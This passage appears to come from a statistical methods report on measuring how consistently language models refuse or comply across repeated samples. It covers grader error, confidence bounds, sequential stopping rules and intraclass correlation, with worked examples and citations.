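| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 16.8 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 19.4 |

Temperature had a large effect on Llama, but Qwen 3 barely changed between 0.3 and 1. The average mode share fell only from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. Combined with the flip rates, these figures imply that flipped requests had an average of about 1.5 of their five responses outside the most common category at both temperatures. Higher temperatures made more requests flip, but the responses to flipped requests were split about as evenly as before.

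Different texts often led to the same decision. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical texts on 17.6 percent of requests, yet its decision changed on only 9.2 percent. These changes were concentrated in certain topics. About nine in ten of the 112 copyright-related requests fell below Larsen's 0.80 threshold for stability, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The rules on quoting copyrighted text are less clear, which probably makes the decision harder for both the model and the grader.

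The number of categories mattered about as much as the temperature. Over all 20 runs, 24.9 percent of requests flipped with three categories, compared with 17.8 or 11.4 percent with two, depending on how Larsen merged the partial answers. Either way, merging cut the share of requests below the 0.80 threshold by about half, from 10.2 percent to 5.3 or 4.8 percent. So roughly half of the apparent instability came from the model moving in or out of the partial category.

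Larsen also asked how many samples an evaluation needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, he repeatedly drew subsets of the 20 runs and checked whether their majority decision matched the majority of all 20. One run matched 92.5 percent of the time, three runs 95.1 percent and ten runs 97.8 percent. He also compared single runs with the majority of the five runs at the same temperature. They matched 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1.

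These figures are too optimistic, because the runs he drew also helped to define the truth. A draw of all 20 runs would match the truth perfectly even if the model were choosing at random. If the model refuses a request exactly half the time, the majority of ten of the 20 runs would match the overall majority about 75 percent of the time, ignoring ties, but the majority of ten fresh runs would match it only 50 percent of the time. The overlap is worse at a fixed temperature, where a single run is a fifth of the runs that define the truth. Comparing two separate sets of runs would avoid the problem.

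The test also concerns the majority decision, which is much easier to get right than a consistency label. For a request with a refusal rate of 0.80, refusals would form the majority in about 97 percent of ten-sample batches, but the nine-in-ten rule would mislabel the request in 38 percent of all batches. Larsen's recommendation of three samples for 95 percent reliability therefore doesn't apply to labels of "consistent" and "variable".

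### Grader error

A change of category can come from the grader instead of the model. Larsen had a second grader, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses of two of the models. The two graders agreed on 89.1 percent of 35,005 responses. That sounds high, but both called most responses refusals, so they would have agreed on 71.2 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieved:

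κ = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62

Much of the disagreement was systematic. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the label closer to full compliance in 81 percent of the disagreements, which suggests that it applied a stricter definition of refusal. Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 32 percent of requests when graded by Llama and 27.3 percent when graded by Claude. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both graders agreed, the flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8 to 17.5 percent. He warns against treating the whole difference as grader noise, since the filter also removes responses that really were borderline.

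Messing found that graders were the main source of error in a safety benchmark too. The choice among three grading models accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average safety rating, while temperature contributed almost nothing. The choice of grader can matter just as much when the graders are simple programs. Verma scored the same 1,319 math responses with three rules for extracting the final answer and got accuracies from 54.6 to 90.4 percent.

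A grader can also give the same text different labels. Larsen compared pairs of identical texts across all temperatures and found that Claude had labeled the two copies differently in 3.61 percent of pairs from Qwen 2.5 and 0.44 percent from Llama. If each label is wrong independently with probability e, two labels for the same text differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Under that assumption, Claude's error rates would be about 1.8 and 0.2 percent.

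Even a 2 percent grading error rate seriously distorts the flip measure. If a model refuses a request every time, the chance that a grader labels all 20 responses correctly is 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent, which leaves a 33 percent chance of at least one false flip. With 100 samples, the chance of a false flip rises to 87 percent. More samples don't correct the measured refusal rate either, since it converges to 0.98 instead of 1.

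Researchers can estimate this error by grading a few hundred responses twice. Grading identical responses once and reusing the label prevents false flips between copies, although a wrong label will then apply to all of them. For longer responses, which rarely match exactly, researchers can take the majority of three grades. If the errors are independent, this cuts a 2 percent error rate to 0.12 percent, and the chance of at least one false flip in 20 samples from 33 percent to about 2 percent. It helps much less with responses on the border between two categories, where the grader may choose almost at random. Those responses need a clearer grading rule.

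The grader's settings should also stay fixed, including its version, instructions and temperature. Larsen ran the Llama grader at temperature zero but left Claude at its default of 1, which he thinks probably added to the noise. His software also took the first category name in the grader's reply as the label, so a reply that mentioned "REFUSE" first, only to reject it, would have counted as a refusal. Asking the grader to return only the label avoids this.

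Finally, the labeling rule can allow a set number of deviations. The table shows the effect for 20 samples, with an assumed grader error rate of 2 percent in the middle column and zero in the last.

| Deviations allowed | Perfectly consistent request labeled "variable" | Request with a rate of 0.80 labeled "consistent" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1% |
| 1 | 6% | 7% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 21% |

Allowing one deviation removes most of the false flips but misses a little real variation. Allowing two removes nearly all of them, but it also counts as consistent a fifth of the requests that the model really does answer differently one time in five. It is therefore better to reduce the grader's error first and then allow only as many deviations as the remaining error requires.

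## How many samples one item needs

After settling the sampling conditions, the categories and the grader, a researcher only has to choose how many times to run a single item. The calculations below cover one wording of one request and assume independent samples. Nowak points out that shared randomness or caching breaks that assumption. For example, if a provider returns the same cached reply ten times, the researcher has one sample.

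### When every sample agrees

Ten refusals in ten runs don't prove that the model always refuses. If the model departs from its usual behavior with probability d, the chance of seeing no deviation in n samples is (1 − d)ⁿ. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound is the value of d that makes this chance exactly 5 percent:

(1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05, so d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When all the samples match, the 95 percent upper bound on the model's deviation rate is 26 percent for 10 samples, 14 percent for 20 and just under 5 percent for 59. A model that deviated more than 26 percent of the time would produce ten matching responses in fewer than 5 percent of batches of ten, so ten matching responses are reasonable evidence that a model deviates no more often than that. But a model that deviates 10 percent of the time would produce them in 35 percent of batches, so they are poor evidence that the rate is below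 10 percent.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a small trial finds no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula and use it to plan trials. In their example, up to 31 percent of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90 percent confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31 percent.

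A common shortcut is the *rule of three*, which puts the 95 percent bound at 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − d) is close to −d when d is small. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. The rule gives 30 percent for 10 samples, where the exact bound is 26 percent, and 3 percent for 100 samples, where the exact bound is 2.95 percent.

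The formula can also be solved for the number of samples. To show that the deviation rate is below d, a researcher needs ln(0.05) / ln(1 − d) samples, rounded up, with no deviation in any of them. That is 29 samples for a rate of 10 percent, 59 for 5 percent and 299 for 1 percent. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same calculation as a stopping rule, but warns against treating a count of zero as a probability of zero. An event with a probability of 0.5 percent will not occur at all in about 0.7 percent of experiments with 1,000 trials.

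The bound has to be higher if a grader checks each response for several behaviors, such as lecturing the user, adding a warning and recommending a professional. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, start from a simple correction that replaces the 3 in the rule of three with ln(M / 0.05) for M behaviors. If none of ten behaviors appears in 59 samples, the researcher can claim that all ten have rates below 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single behavior chosen in advance. Setting M to the number of behaviors that didn't appear would lower the bound, but true rates would then exceed it too often, because M would depend on the same data used to compute the bound.

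### Intervals for mixed results

When some samples deviate, the researcher needs both a lower and an upper bound on the rate. The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, also called the exact binomial interval, provides both. For eight refusals in ten samples, the lower bound is the refusal rate at which eight or more refusals would have a 2.5 percent chance, and the upper bound is the rate at which eight or fewer would. This gives an interval of 0.44 to 0.97. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this interval to the same case, repeated responses to one fixed prompt.

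Many studies use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the measured rate. This formula fails badly for consistent items.

| Method (95 percent, two-sided) | 8 refusals in 10 | 10 refusals in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.55 to 1.05 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.44 to 0.97 | 0.69 to 1.00 |
| Wilson | 0.49 to 0.94 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
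| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.48 to 0.94 | 0.72 to 1.00 |

With ten refusals in ten, the normal approximation has no width at all, as if ten samples had settled the matter. (The Clopper-Pearson figure of 0.69 is lower than the 0.74 implied by the one-sided bound because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5 percent of error at each end.)

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated data with known success rates. The normal approximation's 95 percent intervals contained the true rate too rarely, only 92.5 percent of the time even with 100 observations. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well at every sample size from 3 to 100. Clopper-Pearson intervals never fall short of their stated coverage but tend to be wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval.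 For a consistency label, Clopper-Pearson is still a sensible choice when wrongly labeling an item consistent would be a serious error.

Every interval in the table for eight refusals in ten samples includes both 0.80 and 0.90, so with a threshold of 0.90, the researcher can't tell from these samples which label is right.

### Why unanimity is a moving standard

The flip measure counts an item as consistent only if all its samples agree, so it gets stricter with every extra sample. With n samples, an item with a mode share of 0.95 passes with probability 0.95ⁿ, if we ignore the tiny chance that every sample shows the less common behavior.

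| Samples | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all agree | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |

Suppose two teams test the same model on the same items, all with a mode share of 0.95. The first runs each item five times and reports that 23 percent of items flipped. The second runs each item 20 times and reports 64 percent. Both results are correct, but a reader who compared them would wrongly conclude that the model had become much less stable. Atil and colleagues reduce the risk of this mistake by including the number of runs in the name of their measure, "total agreement rate@N", so a result from 10 runs is labeled @10.

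No formula converts a flip rate from 5 runs to 20, because the answer depends on how the mode shares are spread across the items. A mixture of perfectly stable items and coin flips could have the same flip rate at 5 runs as the items above but a much lower one at 20. A flip rate from 20 runs can be converted to 5 if the study publishes its counts for each item. An item with one deviation in 20 runs would show a flip in 25 percent of random subsets of five, and averaging these percentages over all the items gives the flip rate expected from five runs. Ecologists use a similar method, called rarefaction, to compare the number of species at sites where they collected different numbers of specimens.

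### How often a threshold rule gives the wrong label

A rule that requires a measured mode share of at least 0.90 doesn't drift in this way, because it allows more deviations as the sample grows. With small samples, many labels are still wrong. The table shows the percentage of batches that would label an item "consistent", by the item's true mode share.

| Samples | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
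|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 17 | 33 | 44 | 59 | 77 | 95 |
| 10 | 15 | 38 | 54 | 74 | 91 | >99 |
| 20 | 4 | 21 | 40 | 68 | 92 | >99 |
| 50 | <1 | 5 | 22 | 62 | 96 | >99 |
| 100 | <1 | <1 | 10 | 58 | 99 | >99 |

In the first three columns, every "consistent" label is an error. For an item with a true mode share of 0.80, the error rate falls from 38 percent with 10 samples to 21 percent with 20 and 5 percent with 50. In the last three columns, the error rate is 100 percent minus the value shown. Every value in the first row is 100 because a single response always agrees with itself.

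These figures are binomial sums: for a mode share s and n samples, the chance of a "consistent" label is the sum of C(n, k) sᵏ(1 − s)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every count k that meets the threshold. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) uses the same sum to find how often an unreliable answer would pass an agreement threshold, and derives an upper bound on this chance that roughly squares when the sample size doubles. Errors on items well below the threshold therefore quickly become rare as the sample size grows.

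The number of samples should also suit the threshold. With 20 samples, two can deviate from the mode and the item still reaches 0.90, but with 19 only one can, because 17 out of 19 is 0.89. An item with a true mode share of 0.95 passes 92 percent of the time with 20 samples, but only 75 percent with 19. Even with ten samples, it would pass 91 percent of the time. Using multiples of ten avoids this problem for a threshold of 0.90.

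More samples don't help an item that lies exactly on the threshold. At a true mode share of 0.90, the chance of a "consistent" label falls from 74 percent with 10 samples to 58 percent with 100, and it approaches 50 percent as the sample grows. Items close to the threshold are almost as difficult. The measured share has a standard deviation of √(s(1 − s)/n), and an error rate of 5 percent requires a gap of about 1.645 standard deviations between s and the threshold. So the number of samples needed is roughly

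n = 1.645² × s(1 − s) / (s − 0.90)²

An item needs about 140 samples if its mode share is 0.85, about 2,600 if it is 0.89, and nearly 250,000 if it is 0.899. No fixed number of samples is enough for every item, because another item's mode share could always be closer to the threshold.

### An "undecided" class

A researcher can avoid a forced choice by labeling an item "consistent" only if the data rule out a mode share below 0.90, "variable" only if they rule out a share of 0.90 or more, and "undecided" otherwise. The next table gives the numbers of deviations that lead to each label when the researcher allows a 5 percent chance of error in each direction.

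| Samples | Consistent | Undecided | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | never | 0 to 3 | 4 or more |
| 20 | never | 0 to 4 | 5 or more |
| 30 | 0 | 1 to 6 | 7 or more |
| 50 | 0 or 1 | 2 to 9 | 10 or more |
| 100 | 0 to 4 | 5 to 15 | 16 or more |

Ten or even 20 samples can show that an item is variable but can never show that it is consistent at this standard. Studies that label items "consistent" from ten runs alone therefore don't have enough evidence for any single label. Their labels may often be right, but mostly because many items are far above the threshold.

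In the invented study (140 requests at 0.95 and 60 at 0.80), with 100 samples per request, the researchers could label about 61 requests "consistent" and 52 "variable" with almost no errors. The other 87 would be undecided. With ten samples per request and the nine-in-ten rule, they labeled all 200 but got 35 wrong.

*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar third outcome in its method for finding a model's most common answer. The procedure can stop early with an answer, use its whole budget and then answer, or report that the budget is too small. Liu, Li and colleagues say the last outcome describes the rule and its budget, and doesn't mean that nobody could answer the question. Similarly, "undecided" describes the evidence about an item. It doesn't mean that the model's behavior is somewhere between consistent and variable, and another 200 samples might settle the label.

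### Why small samples make models look too consistent

Small samples are also a problem for researchers who report numbers instead of labels. Suppose a model refuses a request exactly half the time, so its true mode share is 0.50. Ten samples will often split 6-4 or 7-3, and the researcher will record 0.60 or 0.70. No split can produce a value below 0.50, so these overestimates don't average out. The measured mode share averages 0.62 with 10 samples, 0.59 with 20 and 0.54 with 100.

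Nowak proves that with two categories, the measured mode share is never too low on average. Its upward bias is largest for an even split and is at most √(1/(2πn)) for n samples. With 10 samples, this limit is 0.126, and the actual bias for an even split is 0.123. The bias shrinks quickly as the split becomes less even. At a true mode share of 0.80, it is only about 0.001 with 10 samples, because the less common behavior almost never outnumbers the other by chance. The bias therefore matters little for labels near a threshold of 0.90, but it can noticeably raise a model's measured average consistency if many of its items are close to even.

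Entropy estimates are biased in the opposite direction, downward, which also makes the model look steadier than it is. An item with a behavior rate of 0.95 has a true entropy of 0.29 bits, but the estimate from ten samples averages 0.21. In 60 percent of batches, the rarer behavior doesn't appear and the estimate is zero. The bias is worse with many categories, since a small sample is likely to miss several.

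McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, studied this for *semantic entropy*, which groups responses by meaning before calculating the entropy. Their "alphabet" is the set of all meanings that the model might express, including those missing from the sample. The corrections they consider start with the number of categories that appear exactly once, f₁. Many such categories suggest that others remain unseen. The Good-Turing method estimates the share of the distribution that the sample has covered as

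C = 1 − f₁/n

and the alphabet size as k/C, where k is the number of categories in the sample.

For example, ten responses might consist of six refusals, two partial answers, one question back to the user and one change of subject. Two categories appear once, so C is 0.8 and the estimated alphabet size is 4 / 0.8 = 5, one more than the sample contains. The Chao-Shen estimator, which comes from ecology, then corrects the entropy. It multiplies each category's measured share by C to leave room for unseen categories, then divides each category's contribution to the entropy by the chance that a category of that size would appear in the sample. This raises the estimate from 1.57 bits to 2.05.

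McCabe and colleagues propose a hybrid that uses the larger of two estimates of the alphabet size. One is the Good-Turing estimate, and the other is based on how strongly each response implies the others, according to a language model. They tested the hybrid with ten samples per question on five models and four sets of questions, treating the entropy from 100 samples as the truth. It had the smallest average squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Gemma 3 12B on biomedical questions, the error fell from 1.79 without a correction to 0.69.

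These corrections work less well for the items that matter most here. If all ten responses are refusals, no category appears exactly once, so the estimated coverage is complete and the Good-Turing and Chao-Shen estimates don't change. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) proposes a newer estimator that performed well with ten samples on 72 simulated distributions, but shows that it also equals the uncorrected estimate when the sample contains only one category. For the item with a behavior rate of 0.95, the Chao-Shen estimate averages 0.31 bits, close to the true 0.29, but it is 0 when no response deviates and 0.76 when one does. The correction therefore improves an average over many items but makes the value for a single item less stable.

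With two categories, reporting the counts with an interval is simpler than reporting corrected entropy. Corrected entropy is more useful when the set of possible behaviors is open and the researcher wants an average over many items.

### Sampling until the answer is clear

Taking the same number of samples for every item wastes effort. If a model splits 5-5 in its first ten responses to an item, another 90 will add little, while an item at 9-1 may need all 90. *Sequential sampling* lets the researcher stop early on clear items and use the remaining samples on borderline ones.

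The researcher can't check an ordinary 95 percent bound after every sample and stop as soon as it clears the threshold, because each check is another chance to be misled. By the ordinary bound, an item qualifies as "consistent" with no deviations after 29 samples, one after 46, two after 61, three after 76 or four after 89. An item with a true mode share of exactly 0.90 has just under a 5 percent chance of qualifying at each of these points, but about an 11 percent chance of qualifying at one or more of them.

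One solution is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which he developed in the 1940s. It requires the researcher to name two mode shares that the labels must tell apart. For 0.95 and 0.80, with errors of about 5 percent, the procedure is:

1. Start with a score of 0.
2. Run the model once. Add 1 to the score if the response belongs to the item's usual category, and subtract 8 if it doesn't. The usual category is whichever one leads so far, and if the lead changes, recalculate the score.
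3. Stop and label the item "consistent" if the score reaches +18, or "variable" if it falls to −18 or below.
4. Otherwise, repeat step 2. If the item reaches a preset limit, such as 100 samples, label it "undecided".

Each result's weight depends on how strongly it favors one mode share over the other. A usual response is 1.19 times (0.95/0.80) as likely if the true share is 0.95 as if it is 0.80. A deviation is 4 times (0.20/0.05) as likely if the true share is 0.80 as if it is 0.95. Since 1.19 to the eighth power is about 4, one deviation cancels about eight usual responses.

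An item at 0.95 needs 31 samples on average under this rule and gets the wrong label 2.8 percent of the time. An item at 0.80 needs 24 and gets the wrong label 4.5 percent of the time. For the 200 requests in the invented study, the rule requires about 5,700 responses and produces six or seven wrong labels. Taking 50 samples of every request would require 10,000 responses and produce about eight wrong labels.

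The test gives no guarantee for items whose mode share falls between the two shares. At a mode share of 0.89, the score does not tend to rise or fall, and the item gets an almost arbitrary label after about 45 samples. Researchers who want a guarantee at the threshold itself need a different method.

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, provide one. They aim to certify that a chosen answer is the model's most common one, and part of their method is a lower bound on that answer's probability that remains valid however often the researcher checks it. The bound works like a series of bets. To test whether a mode share is above 0.90, the researcher starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.1 after each usual response and by 0.1 after each deviation. If the true share is exactly 0.90, the stake stays the same on average, since 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If the share is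 lower, the stake shrinks on average. A gambler making fair or unfavorable bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. So if the stake reaches 20, the researcher can label the item "consistent" with an error rate of at most 5 percent, even if they check after every sample.

With these bets, 32 usual responses in a row are enough to certify an item, only three more than the 29 in a fixed design. But a single deviation cancels about 24 usual responses. With smaller bets, which multiply the stake by 1.05 after a usual response and by 0.55 after a deviation, a deviation cancels only about 12 usual responses, but certification takes 62 in a row. The best bet size depends on the unknown mode share, so Ota and colleagues divide the initial stake among bets of different sizes. Splitting it equally between these two sizes would certify an item after 37 usual responses in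 a row. The guarantee requires the researcher to choose the usual category in advance, perhaps from a few pilot samples that don't count toward the result.

A second set of bets can test whether an item is "variable", multiplying its stake by 0.9 after each usual response and by 1.9 after each deviation. The stake would typically reach 20 after about a dozen samples for an item that splits evenly, and after about 75 for an item at 0.80. An item at 0.95 would need roughly 200 samples to qualify as "consistent", since the method has to distinguish it from 0.90 and not just from 0.80. With a limit of 100 samples, many such items would remain undecided.

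Like Larsen's subsampling test, most published stopping rules for language models only address which answer is most common. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) gives a simple rule of this kind for two possible answers. If the more common answer has a known probability of 0.80, the researcher can stop with 95 percent confidence once one answer leads by three. If the probability is 0.60, the lead must be eight. A researcher who used the lead of three for consistency labels could stop after three refusals in a row, when the upper bound on the deviation rate is still 63 percent.

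Formal guarantees also need more samples than many teams plan for. Liu, Li and colleagues tested their method with at most 16 responses per math problem, too few for the version with proven error limits, so they used a version without those guarantees. On a set of grade-school problems, it took 22.3 percent fewer samples than a fixed eight per question but gave no answer on 18.8 percent of the problems.

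Sequential sampling complicates later analysis. Items get different numbers of samples, and stopping when the results look extreme makes the measured rates slightly too extreme on average. If the study will also use the rates, or estimate the reliability of the whole set of labels, it makes sense to give every item the same minimum number of samples and record how many samples each one received.

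### Rare behaviors

For some requests, even a deviation rate of 1 in 1,000 matters. Ruling out that rate takes 2,995 samples without a deviation, and ruling out 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Estimating such a low rate takes even more. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) says it would take around a million responses for an event of about 1 in 100,000, and nearly all of them would be ordinary. The paper also notes that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so even a one-in-a-million failure could occur thousands of times daily.

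Their alternative generates many responses in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy unfinished responses that seem to be heading toward the rare behavior and drop some of the ordinary ones. Reweighting the responses at each pause keeps the estimate correct on average. *Importance sampling* instead draws responses from an altered model that shows the behavior more often, then reweights them according to how likely the original model was to produce them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes work that creates the altered model by steering the original's internal activations toward unsafe responses. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful continuations of a prompt and add up their exact probabilities. The total is a lower bound on the true rate with no sampling error, but it can't show that the rate is low.

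Other methods apply to many prompts at once. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues found that a small share of inputs caused most failures on math problems. They needed up to 156 times fewer runs when they concentrated on those inputs. This helps estimate a model's overall failure rate but doesn't label individual items.

The three methods for a single prompt rely on token probabilities or on access to the model's internals or generation process. Someone testing a closed model through an ordinary API usually has none of these, and can only sample directly and report the upper bound. If the model refuses in all 300 of 300 runs, they can report with 95 percent confidence that its compliance rate is at most 1 percent.

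## Measuring the reliability of a whole set of labels

Most studies draw their conclusions from a whole set of items, for example by correlating a model's predictions with its refusal rates. A few badly measured items then matter less than how well the measurements separate the items overall, which reliability measures. In the invented study, the reliability followed directly from the true behavior rates, but real researchers don't know those rates and have to estimate it from the samples. The methods below assume one wording per item and the same number of independent samples, n, for every item.

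### The intraclass correlation

The *one-way model* writes the result of sample j on item i as

Yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

If a refusal counts as 1 and compliance as 0, μ is the average refusal rate over all items, aᵢ is the distance of item i's behavior rate from that average, and eᵢⱼ is the distance of one sample from the item's own rate. The variance of the aᵢ is the between-item variance, σ_b². The average variance of the eᵢⱼ is the within-item variance, σ_w². The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the between-item share of the total:

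ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

This is the reliability of a single sample. It is also the correlation between the first and second samples across a large set of items.

The researcher can estimate it in four steps:

1. For each item, multiply p̂(1 − p̂) by n/(n − 1), where p̂ is the measured rate. Eight refusals in ten give 0.16 × 10/9 = 0.178. The average over all items is the mean square within items (MSW), which estimates σ_w².
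2. Calculate the variance of the measured rates across items and multiply it by n. This is the mean square between items (MSB).
3. Estimate σ_b² as (MSB − MSW)/n.
4. Estimate the ICC as (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (n − 1) MSW).

Step 3 subtracts σ_w²/n because sampling error adds that much, on average, to the variance of the measured rates. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter makes the same correction when it estimates how much models differ in ability.

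With ten samples for each of the 200 requests in the invented study, MSW would be about 0.081 and MSB about 1.26. The estimated ICC is then (1.26 − 0.081) / (1.26 + 9 × 0.081), or 0.59, which matches the single-sample reliability calculated from the true rates.

Both variance estimates are correct on average, but their ratio tends to be slightly too low when there are few items. In *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient*, Atenafu, Hamid and colleagues (2012) simulated data with a true ICC of 0.5. With ten items, the estimates averaged 0.47 when the true values followed a normal distribution and 0.44 when they were skewed. With 50 items, both averages were 0.49. The bias is therefore negligible for a set of 200 requests.

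Random error is usually a bigger concern. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models solve 99 programming problems five times each at a temperature of 0.3 or the nearest available setting. They excluded two models with inconsistent settings, and the ICC of the other 14 ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. Gemini 3 Flash's ICC of 0.59 had a 95 percent interval from 0.44 to 0.71. More runs would narrow such an interval only a little, because much of the uncertainty comes from having only 99 problems. When they estimated the ICC from two or three runs on half the problems and checked it against the other half, the average error was about 0.10, and it was still 0.08 with all five runs on both halves.

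The one-way model also assumes that the order of the runs doesn't matter. That assumption would fail if the provider updated the model being tested between the first and second runs. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest comparing the one-way ICC with two other common forms that account for systematic differences between rounds of measurement. If all three give nearly the same value, there is probably no such difference. This check requires each round of runs to cover every item before the next round starts.

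### Reliability with more than one sample

The *Spearman-Brown formula* converts the ICC, written ρ here, into the reliability of a rate measured with n samples:

Rₙ = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

It follows from dividing the within-item variance by n while the between-item variance stays the same. Solving for n gives the number of samples needed for a target reliability R:

n = R/(1 − R) × (1 − ρ)/ρ

The ICC can differ greatly between sets of questions, even for one model. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for reasoning and tools such as web search. For GPT-4o, they reported an ICC of 0.561 on the easiest level and 0.304 on the hardest. For a target reliability of 0.8, the first factor is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The easiest level then requires 4 × 0.439/0.561 = 3.1 samples, which rounds up to 4, and the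 hardest requires 4 × 0.696/0.304 = 9.2, which rounds up to 10. A target of 0.9 would require 8 samples on the easiest level and 21 on the hardest.

The formula assumes that the additional measurements are as good as the existing ones and correlate with them equally. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies the formula to a panel of five AI judges from different developers and calls the assumption approximate there. New runs of one model under fixed conditions satisfy the assumption almost by definition.

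Researchers can also check reliability without the one-way model by splitting each item's samples into two halves and correlating the measured rates across items. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) did this with 50 responses from Qwen3-8B to each question in six benchmarks. The rank correlation between the two halves' shares of correct answers was at least 0.85 on every benchmark. A split-half correlation estimates the reliability of rates measured from half the samples, and the Spearman-Brown formula with n = 2 converts it to the reliability of the full set. In the invented study, two halves of five samples would correlate at about 0.88, which gives 2 × 0.88 / 1.88 = 0.94 for all ten.

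### Why the same number of samples gives different reliability

Reliability depends on how the behavior rates are spread across the items. The *beta-binomial model* makes reliability easy to calculate. It assumes that the true rates follow a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Most rates lie near 0 or 1 when both parameters are below 1, and the rates cluster around the mean, a/(a + b), when both are large.

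For a beta distribution, the average within-item variance is exactly a + b times the between-item variance. Substituting this into the definition of reliability gives

Rₙ = n / (n + a + b)

Reliability therefore depends on how large the number of samples, n, is relative to the fixed sum a + b. It reaches 0.5 when n equals a + b and 0.8 when n is four times a + b.

Two sets of requests can have the same average refusal rate, 0.5, but need different numbers of samples to reach the same reliability. In the first set, a = b = 0.5, and most requests almost always or almost never lead to a refusal. Four samples per request give a reliability of 0.8, and ten give 0.91. In the second set, a = b = 5, and about nine in ten requests have refusal rates between 0.25 and 0.75. Ten samples per request give a reliability of only 0.5, and reaching 0.8 takes 40. The model, grader and sampling procedure could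 be the same for both sets.

Real benchmarks often resemble the first set. When Zhou and colleagues fitted beta distributions to their programming results, both parameters were below 1 for every model. For GPT-4.1, they were 0.17 and 0.11, which puts the reliability of a single run at 1/1.28, or 0.78. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 percent of the problems. A set of borderline requests, which researchers might choose because they expect the model's responses to vary, would probably be closer to the second set. The number of samples that was enough for a coding benchmark may be far too small for such requests.

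A reliability figure from another study is only a rough guide, even if the model is the same. Researchers need to estimate reliability again whenever they change the items. For example, removing the easy cases from a set lowers the reliability of the remaining measurements without making any of them less precise.

### A study with 64 trials per question

Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of GAIA's 165 validation questions. They proposed reporting the ICC alongside accuracy. Their ICC estimate fell as they added trials, and they concluded that it "converges" after 8 to 16 trials on structured tasks and after at least 32 on complex reasoning.

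Most of this fall comes from their estimator. It uses the variance of the measured success rates as the between-question variance, without subtracting sampling error, so the estimate contains an extra σ_w²/T, where T is the number of trials. This term is large at two trials and close to zero at 64, so the estimated ICC would drift downward even if the agent and the questions stayed the same.

Their published figures are enough to test this explanation. For GPT-4o on Level 1, they report a between-question variance of 0.100 and an ICC of 0.561 at 64 trials. This implies a within-question variance of 0.100 × 0.439/0.561 = 0.078. Removing the sampling error, 0.078/64, leaves a true between-question variance of about 0.099 and an ICC of 0.558. Their formula would then be expected to give

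(0.099 + 0.078/T) / (0.099 + 0.078/T + 0.078)

The third column below lists these predictions. The last column instead takes each reported value and removes the sampling error from it.

| Trials | Reported ICC | Predicted from the bias alone | Reported value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.638 | 0.573 |
| 4 | 0.614 | 0.602 | 0.573 |
| 8 | 0.587 | 0.581 | 0.565 |
| 16 | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.562 |
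| 32 | 0.567 | 0.564 | 0.561 |
| 64 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.558 |

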